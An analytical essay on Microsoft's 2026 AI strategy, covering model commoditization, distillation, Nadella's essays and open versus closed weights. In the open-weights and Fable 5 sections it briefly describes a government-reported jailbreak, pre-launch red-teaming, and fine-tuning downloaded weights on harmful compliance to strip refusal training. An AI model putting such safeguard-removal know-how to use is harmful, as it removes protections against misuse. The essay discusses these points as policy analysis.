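Both reasons are sensible, but the new terms also expose cloud providers to more competition. Since April 2026, companies have been able to get OpenAI's models from Amazon or Google, as they already could with Claude, and this wider availability makes it easier for them to switch hosts.

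### The MAI models

On 2 June 2026, at its Build conference, Microsoft announced seven models of its own: two for images, two for speech, and one each for transcription, coding and reasoning. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, introduced them in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026).

The reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, is a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters. It uses only 35 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. It scored 97% on a 2025 set of competition mathematics problems, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests work on real software projects, it scored 53%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. In a blind comparison of answers to 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, uses 5 billion parameters at a time and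 scored 51% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026).

This was fast progress, since the previous November Dwarkesh Patel had pointed out to Nadella that Microsoft's latest text model was 36th on a public leaderboard. But Microsoft reported most of these scores itself, and it compared its reasoning model with GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.5 was already out. The Decoder's headline, *Microsoft tops Google in image generation while playing catch up on reasoning*, is a fair summary.

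Microsoft promoted the models' "clean lineage". It trained them from scratch on licensed data, without distilling other companies' models or including text those models had written. Part of the appeal is legal, since a business can license such a model without worrying about where its abilities came from. Microsoft AI also argued that a model trained to imitate another is tied to that model's design and adapts badly to new situations.

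Nadella also gave the weaknesses of open-weight models as one reason for training models from scratch. Many of them, he said in Latent Space's *Satya Nadella*, "look great on one benchmark or two" but do less well in practice. This is in tension with his winner's curse argument seven months earlier, in November, which relied on open checkpoints being good enough for anyone with data and scaffolding.

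Suleyman wrote of "zero distillation", which seems to conflict with the final-stage distillation from OpenAI's models that Nadella described to Thompson. Both can be right if Nadella meant versions that Microsoft tunes for its own products, though he did not say so. He called the method RKLD, an abbreviation usually used for distillation with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training of this kind reduces the sum, over possible answers *x*, of

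*student(x) × log [student(x) / teacher(x)]*

where *student(x)* and *teacher(x)* are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. Suppose the teacher splits its probability almost equally between two good answers and gives a bad one 0.1%. A student that always gives the first good answer has a penalty of about 0.7. A student that gives the first good answer half the time and the bad one the other half has a penalty of about 3.1. The method therefore teaches a small model to do some of what the teacher does well and to avoid what the teacher would not do, without having to reproduce everything. It works best with the teacher's exact probabilities, which Microsoft can compute because its license covers the weights of OpenAI's models.

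Microsoft's showpiece demonstration at Build involved Land O'Lakes, an American dairy cooperative that wanted to automate tasks in formulating butter. Microsoft first ran the work on GPT-5.5 and collected traces, step-by-step records of what the model did. It then trained a much smaller model on those traces. Nadella told Thompson that a 5-billion-parameter model had delivered the same outcome as one with 500 billion, and asked "why would I not use that?" On Latent Space, he said the small model had done better.

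Accounts differ on which model the demonstration used. Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026) names MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion parameters at a time, not 5 billion. Bersin also reports that Land O'Lakes supplied thousands of documents, emails and Teams messages, and that a Microsoft product manager called the result more accurate than GPT-5.5 and ten times as cost-efficient.

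Even so, the demonstration is the clearest example Microsoft has given of being "one copy away". A company with the right records could replace a frontier model with a much cheaper one for one narrow job. But the small model was trained on GPT-5.5's output, so the company had to use the expensive model first, and it would probably want a new expensive model when the job changed. The demonstration fits a market in which companies keep using frontier models for new work and move the routine part of it to cheap specialized models.

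Microsoft also said that a MAI model tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 while being up to ten times more efficient. According to a footnote, the tenfold figure is a projection from public GPT prices and scaled MAI prices, so some of the gap may come from OpenAI's profit margin rather than better engineering.

By late July there was evidence from products in daily use. Suleyman reported in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) that MAI models were in many cases saving 50% to 90% of the cost of the chips that run them. He also described MDASH, Microsoft's scaffolding for finding security flaws, which sends up to 90% of tasks to a small MAI model and uses GPT-5.4 for the hardest 10%. MDASH beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on a security benchmark at half the cost. It still needed a large model for the hardest tasks, but it supports Nadella's view of scaffolding better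 than the butter demonstration does, because the whole system beat a frontier model rather than just matching one on a single task.

### Why build models if models are a commodity?

In November Nadella gave two reasons for Microsoft to develop its own models rather than simply buy the cheapest available, even though it expected models to become a commodity. Its products needed models that were fast and cheap for particular uses, and its researchers had to be ready for later breakthroughs. He did not want to use computing power to duplicate GPT, which Microsoft already had access to.

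In June he added that customers needed a model they could change. With its Frontier Tuning service, Microsoft trains a MAI model inside a copy of the customer's work, and the customer controls the result. Thompson asked whether customization this deep was possible only with MAI models, and Nadella said it was. He also thought it was pointless to design AI chips without a model to design them around. Microsoft AI reported 1.4 times the performance per watt when it ran MAI models on Microsoft's Maia 200 chip.

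Cost is another reason for Microsoft to build its own models. Bersin quotes Suleyman as saying "We pay a lot of money to Anthropic", and reports that the goal is to reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost. If Claude were already a commodity, sold for little more than the cost of running it, Microsoft would have much less to gain by making a substitute. Building models makes sense for a company that expects them to become cheap but still pays high prices for them, and it helps bring those prices down. It also gives Microsoft some protection against losing access to OpenAI's models, since its license to them ends in 2032.

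### Token capital and the replacement test

On 14 June 2026, less than two weeks after Build, Nadella published an essay called "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". It got more than 28 million views on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. The essay suited Microsoft's business, as Ojha pointed out in *Satya's Convenient Truth*.

In passages reproduced in Climateer Invest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026), Nadella wrote that every company will need both human capital, which is its people's knowledge, judgment and relationships, and token capital, which is the AI capability it builds and owns. He thought picking the best model mattered less than having a "learning loop" in which each kind of capital adds to the other.

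In this loop, a company writes private tests, or evals, that measure whether a model does the company's particular work well. It also builds a private training environment, where a model can practice on records of real tasks, and keeps a searchable store of what the organization knows. As people correct the model's mistakes, they produce better records and harder tests, which the company uses in the next round of training. Nadella told Thompson that private evals may be the most important intellectual property a firm creates.

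He proposed testing whether a company is in control by asking if it could replace its general-purpose model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up. Suppose an insurer's current model scores 70 on its private test of claims handling, and 85 after training in the insurer's environment. A new model from another maker scores 78 before that training. If the insurer can put the new model through the same training and reach 85 or more, it passes. If its expertise exists only in the old model's weights, it has to choose between starting again at 78 and staying with its current supplier.

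The adjusted weights do not carry over to a different model, so the insurer needs to own the tests, the records and the training environment. To switch, it also needs a new model whose maker allows this kind of training. This limited switching in June 2026, because MAI was the only family that Microsoft would customize so deeply.

Nadella's concern also changed. In November he saw model companies as the ones at risk of having their work copied, but in the June essay he warned that models could absorb and commoditize the expertise of whole industries. On Latent Space he said that a model may need only a few examples to pick up what is new about a company's way of working, which raises the question of how to protect it. This is close to the future that Dwarkesh Patel had described and Nadella had thought unlikely. Nadella's main reason for thinking it would not last was now political. He compared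 it to the first phase of globalization, which hollowed out industrial economies while GDP looked fine, and wrote that there was "no societal permission" for AI to do the same. That is a good reason to expect a backlash, but not to expect it to come in time or succeed.

Microsoft worked closely with Anthropic to build Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks across Outlook, Teams and the Office applications, using the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Thompson suggested to Nadella that the model and the scaffolding were so closely integrated that Microsoft could not easily switch to another model. Nadella disagreed, saying that the version he was using already ran mostly on GPT. He said every Microsoft product would offer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as the customer's own.

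Thompson conceded the point during the interview, but in notes added to the published version he wrote that he could find no documentation for using Cowork with non-Anthropic models, and that Microsoft's FAQ still listed only Anthropic's. Nadella was probably describing an internal version. Microsoft's release log, *(Co)work in Progress* (2026) by ilyagrebnov, records that Microsoft added GPT-5.5 when Cowork became generally available, apparently later that June, and GPT-5.6 after that.

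So Nadella's claim that Microsoft could swap the models was premature, but it came true. It is less clear whether the models are interchangeable for users. When Cowork became generally available, its automatic setting sent slides and graphics to Anthropic's models and in-depth research to OpenAI's, and Microsoft planned to send everyday tasks to a cheaper model of its own.

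## Open weights, ownership of data and the market evidence, July to December 2026

On 12 July 2026, four weeks after his essay on token capital, Nadella published another on X, "The Reverse Information Paradox". He had warned in June that models could absorb what whole industries know, and in the new essay he tried to explain how a company might give that knowledge away just by using a model every day.

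### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

The original paradox comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who asked in 1962 why free markets invest too little in research. One reason is that information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. An engineer who knows how to cut a factory's fuel bill may be unable to prove it without explaining the method. A patent helps because it lets the engineer explain the method and still charge for its use.

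Nadella argued that AI puts the buyer at risk instead. "You essentially pay for intelligence twice", he wrote in passages quoted by PPC Land, once with money and again with the private knowledge the model needs to do the job well. The knowledge leaks through what he called "exhaust", meaning the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and especially the corrections people make.

Suppose an insurer's model approves a claim for a flooded basement. An experienced adjuster rejects it, noting that in this district the water usually comes from the drains, which the policy excludes. The insurer now has a wrong answer, a right answer and a reason for the same case, which is the kind of material developers use to train models. One correction reveals very little, but with ten thousand the model's supplier might teach its next model much of what the adjuster knows, and could sell that model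 to other insurers.

The parallel with Arrow is loose. Arrow's seller may never get paid, whereas Nadella's buyer gets the service and keeps its knowledge but may no longer be the only one who has it. Companies already take this risk with consultants and outside lawyers, who learn from one client and then work for another, and they manage it mostly through contracts.

### What suppliers may learn from their customers

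OpenAI stopped training on data sent through its API in March 2023, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic has a similar rule for at least one business product, a connector that lets Claude read customer records in HubSpot's marketing software. According to the documentation that PPC Land cites, Anthropic does not train on this data except in specific cases, such as when customers give feedback or join a training program. Under terms like these, the adjuster's corrections would not normally be used to train the next model. Nadella wrote as if models routinely learn from customers' corrections, which is misleading for business customers. However, the feedback exception could still allow training on some corrections, since a comment on a bad answer is the sort of correction he had in mind.

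He also made a broader complaint, that suppliers reserve the right to learn from "usage and interaction data". Without training on customers' documents, a supplier could count which tasks they run most often and how often they accept the result. It could then build a product for the most common tasks, and customers would find this hard to detect. Nadella had said in 2024 that bans on distillation are hard to enforce, and a customer would also find it hard to enforce a supplier's promise not to train. But none of this is evidence that suppliers break their promises. The essay cited no research on how much knowledge leaks and did not estimate its value.

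Customers can sometimes get terms changed. In July HubSpot withdrew new terms within four days of publishing them, after customers asked how a setting for AI training interacted with a separate feature that pools data from participating accounts.

Nadella also complained that AI companies claim fair use when they train on public data but restrict their own customers from distilling their models, which he called "ironic". Such restrictions are also a practical obstacle to his plans for customers. For its butter demonstration in June, Microsoft trained a small model on the recorded work of GPT-5.5. Microsoft has unusually broad rights to OpenAI's technology, but a company that wants to do the same with another maker's model may need permission it does not have. Nadella predicted that businesses would demand the right to train on outputs from their own tasks.

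He gave five remedies, all beginning with C:

- **Control:** write private evals, and keep ownership of the organization's records, feedback and model outputs.
- **Capability:** train models on real work inside the company's own protected part of the cloud.
- **Choice:** make sure the company could carry on if any one model were taken away.
- **Cost:** keep the software that coordinates the work separate from the models, so that each task can go to the most economical one.
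- **Compound:** combine the other four into a learning loop that keeps adding to the firm's value.

In Nadella's view, nothing should leave this protected area without the company's consent, not even the exhaust. PPC Land points out that he named no Microsoft product or contract clause that would guarantee this, and did not explain how a small company without the engineers could manage it.

### The block on Fable 5

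"Choice" was a timely item because, a month earlier, the US government had taken one of the most capable models off the market in an evening.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an export control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

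The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models.

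The block was a good argument for having a second supplier, and *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it had made companies consider one. But it is not evidence that models are interchangeable, because if they were, losing Fable 5 for two and a half weeks would have been a minor nuisance. Such an order most threatens companies that can't find another model as good. Many customers could also have kept working by switching to an older Claude model, but they would still have depended on the same supplier.

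On Microsoft's earnings call later in July, Nadella went further and said that "every model is substitutable". This is a reasonable description of how Microsoft wants to build its products, but as a claim about the models themselves, it is stronger than anything he had said to Dwarkesh Patel the previous November, and he later qualified it in his December essay.

### Weights that nobody can recall

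An open-weight model gives a company more protection against an order like this, because the company can run its own copy and the maker cannot switch it off. The maker's lack of control over such copies is also the main safety objection to publishing weights.

The maker of a closed model can add filters, watch for misuse, close accounts and, as in June, withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can leave out the filters. They can also train the model a little further on examples of it obeying harmful requests, which can undo much of its training to refuse them. If testers later discover a dangerous ability, the maker can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it.

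On the All-In podcast in September, Nadella called open models a real and welcome check on closed ones. He also said that dangerous behavior by an AI agent is a defect that developers should stop and fix, and that models need outside testing. These positions are hard to combine for open-weight models. Microsoft can withdraw a model that it hosts, but neither Microsoft nor the model's developer can fix copies that other people have downloaded, so most of the outside testing has to happen before release.

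According to Anthropic's June statement, the company, the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards very broadly, but Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible. If careful testing still misses things, it matters a great deal whether the developer can act on what it learns after the release.

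The case for open weights is partly about who controls AI. In July Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling. Nolan connects the release to the company's stated view that a handful of firms should not control AI. Defenders of open weights also ask how much danger a new release adds if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument for its closed model when it said that other public models could find the same flaws.

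That argument works well for models far behind the frontier and badly for those close to it. This is a problem for Nadella's position, because an open model has to be fairly close to the frontier to limit what companies can charge for closed models on difficult work. The closer it gets, the less confident anyone can be that publishing it adds no new danger. The conflict largely disappears for simpler work, since a model can sort invoices well without being able to break into computers.

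Nadella became more cautious during the autumn. In October he told the podcast 20VC that he had been wrong to think alignment would come with scale, according to *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026). In December he said that how to pace AI development was the right debate to have. He also welcomed the White House's AI accord, although Microsoft was not one of the six companies that had signed it in September.

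### How much intelligence a task is worth

The latest version of Nadella's economic argument concerns tasks more than models. *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, 2026), written on 6 December, distinguishes the frontier of building intelligence from the frontier of building *with* it. Nadella measures the second by the cost of getting a result. He thinks companies should buy intelligence by a rule he borrowed from the economist George Stigler, who asked in 1961 how long a shopper should go on comparing prices. Each further search tends to save less than the one before, so the shopper should stop when the expected saving falls below the cost of another search.

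A small model might process 1,000 claims for $1 and get 30 of them wrong, while a frontier model might do the same work for $20 and get 25 wrong. If each mistake costs $2 to correct, the frontier model saves $10 in corrections but costs $19 more, so the small model is the better buy. If each mistake costs $50, the frontier model saves $250 and is well worth the extra $19. This arithmetic supports Nadella's advice that companies send routine work to small models and spend more where results vary and the stakes are high.

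Some of the work may not need a language model. Microsoft and its customers are using what Nadella calls decision engines, which choose from a fixed set of options in milliseconds and cost far less to run. One use is deciding when a task needs a larger model.

His main example is a system Microsoft built with Unilever, the consumer goods company, to process trade claims. The team began with a frontier model, built a benchmark and collected claims data and traces. It then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well on that benchmark, at "a fraction of the cost". Nadella gave no scores or prices, so it is unclear how close the match was or how much Unilever saved. But the example supports his case about open models better than the butter demonstration does, because Unilever could keep control of the result without depending on a model maker.

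The example also changes the winner's curse argument, which depended on imitators catching up with the latest frontier model. Here they only need a model good enough for the task, and processing a claim gets no harder when a lab releases a better model. Nadella says many well-defined business tasks are becoming "saturated" in this sense, and that models are already capable enough for much everyday office work. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, but for a saturated task the size of that delay no longer matters.

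Still, companies do not have a fixed list of tasks. Each new frontier model may make a valuable job possible for the first time, and its maker can charge a high price for that job until something cheaper can do it. In Nadella's method, companies start with the most capable model available, and he wants them to redesign their work as well as automate it, which would keep creating tasks that are not yet saturated. How much frontier makers earn would then depend on whether new uses appear faster than old ones become routine. Nadella did not estimate either rate.

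He also wrote that "difficult work and edge cases" should go to frontier models, which is more careful than saying every model is substitutable. Models can replace one another only for some tasks, and the price of the best model depends on how much people will pay to have the other tasks done.

GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which combines several models on a coding task, somewhat supports Nadella's view that the software around the models matters. He said that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had just ranked Fusion first on its index of coding agents, and that Fusion gave frontier-level results at significantly lower cost. He also said that he never picks a model himself and mostly just chooses the level of effort, a choice he expects to become automatic too.

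### Usage and market value

On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft reported that over 10,000 Foundry customers were using more than one model and 5,000 were using open ones. The first number supports the claim that there will be several winners, since these customers have not settled on a single model. It is weaker evidence that models are interchangeable, because a company might use one model to transcribe calls and another to write code, and neither could replace the other. The second number shows demand for open models on Azure, though a company running a small trial counts the same as one that has moved all its work.

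Open models also accounted for 29% of the traffic through the AI gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, Nolan reported in July. A gateway gives developers one connection to many models, so the figure comes closer to showing what people choose when switching is easy, though its users are probably more willing to switch models than most businesses. A large share of traffic can also bring in a small share of revenue. If the figure counts tokens, and an open model's tokens cost a tenth as much as a closed model's, open models would receive only about 4% of the spending.

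Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Nolan that he too was seeing companies move from frontier suppliers to open models for lower costs and more transparency. Amazon rents out the computers those companies would use to run open models.

Anthropic's flotation is the strongest evidence against commoditization. After its first day of trading on 19 November, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press (November 2026). Investors were betting on very large future profits from a business whose main product is its models. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that models will become interchangeable, or that most of the profit will go to the layers around them. It is consistent with the claim that there will be several winners, because a few model makers could all earn high profits. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the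 market in much this way in July when he called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly. But the share price reflects only investors' forecasts, and investors have badly overvalued new technology companies before.

The surrounding layers were doing well too. Open Magazine's *Microsoft's AI strategy* reported that by October Azure's revenue had passed $100 billion and Microsoft 365 Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats. This supports part of Nadella's claim about profit, since customers are paying for both the cloud and the application. But the figures don't show how much profit either layer makes, and both layers depend partly on the model makers. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed to buying $280 billion of computing from Azure. If competition wiped out their margins, they might struggle to pay for it, and Azure would lose some of the business that now makes it look like the safer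 place to earn money.

### Whose lock-in?

Nearly everyone who wrote about the July essay noticed that Microsoft sells the kind of solution Nadella proposed. Nolan called him "a bit self-serving", since Azure offers the kind of protected environment and coordinating software he recommended, but also found it surprising that he would criticize model makers in which Microsoft had invested billions. *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger* accepts that the problem is real and calls him the chief executive with most to lose if companies keep this knowledge outside his cloud. Allen (2026), in *Satya Nadella's Reverse Information Paradox Could Change How Enterprises Think About AI*, is more sympathetic, noting the fit with Microsoft's strategy but giving Nadella credit for taking the customer's side.

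Nadella could be right whatever his motives, but the more serious criticism is that his advice would replace one kind of dependence with another. ProMarket describes a learning loop as the plumbing around a model, which Microsoft sells through Azure and bills by use. The more of it a company builds, the more it relies on Azure's other services, whichever model it uses. The company would also have few alternatives, since the fourth-largest cloud provider, Oracle, has only 4% of the market.

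Nadella answers that the customer should own everything the loop produces, including the tests, the records and the adjusted weights, and should be able to use them with other models. This would be better than leaving the knowledge with a model maker. However, under "Choice" he asks only what happens if a company loses a *model*. A company worried about lock-in should also ask what happens if it loses its cloud provider.

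Some of the loop would survive the move because tests, records and the weights of a tuned open model like Unilever's are all files. The model could run on Amazon's machines or the company's own. A tuned closed model can move only if its maker allows it. The hardest part to move is probably the software that connects the model to a company's documents, permissions and daily work, because engineers may have built it around services that exist only on Azure.

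Moving the loop to Azure also puts Microsoft in the position Nadella warned about, because it would host the prompts, corrections and private tests while developing its own models. The boundary he proposed would have to apply to Microsoft too, and customers would depend on Microsoft's contract for that protection, much as they now depend on OpenAI's or Anthropic's.
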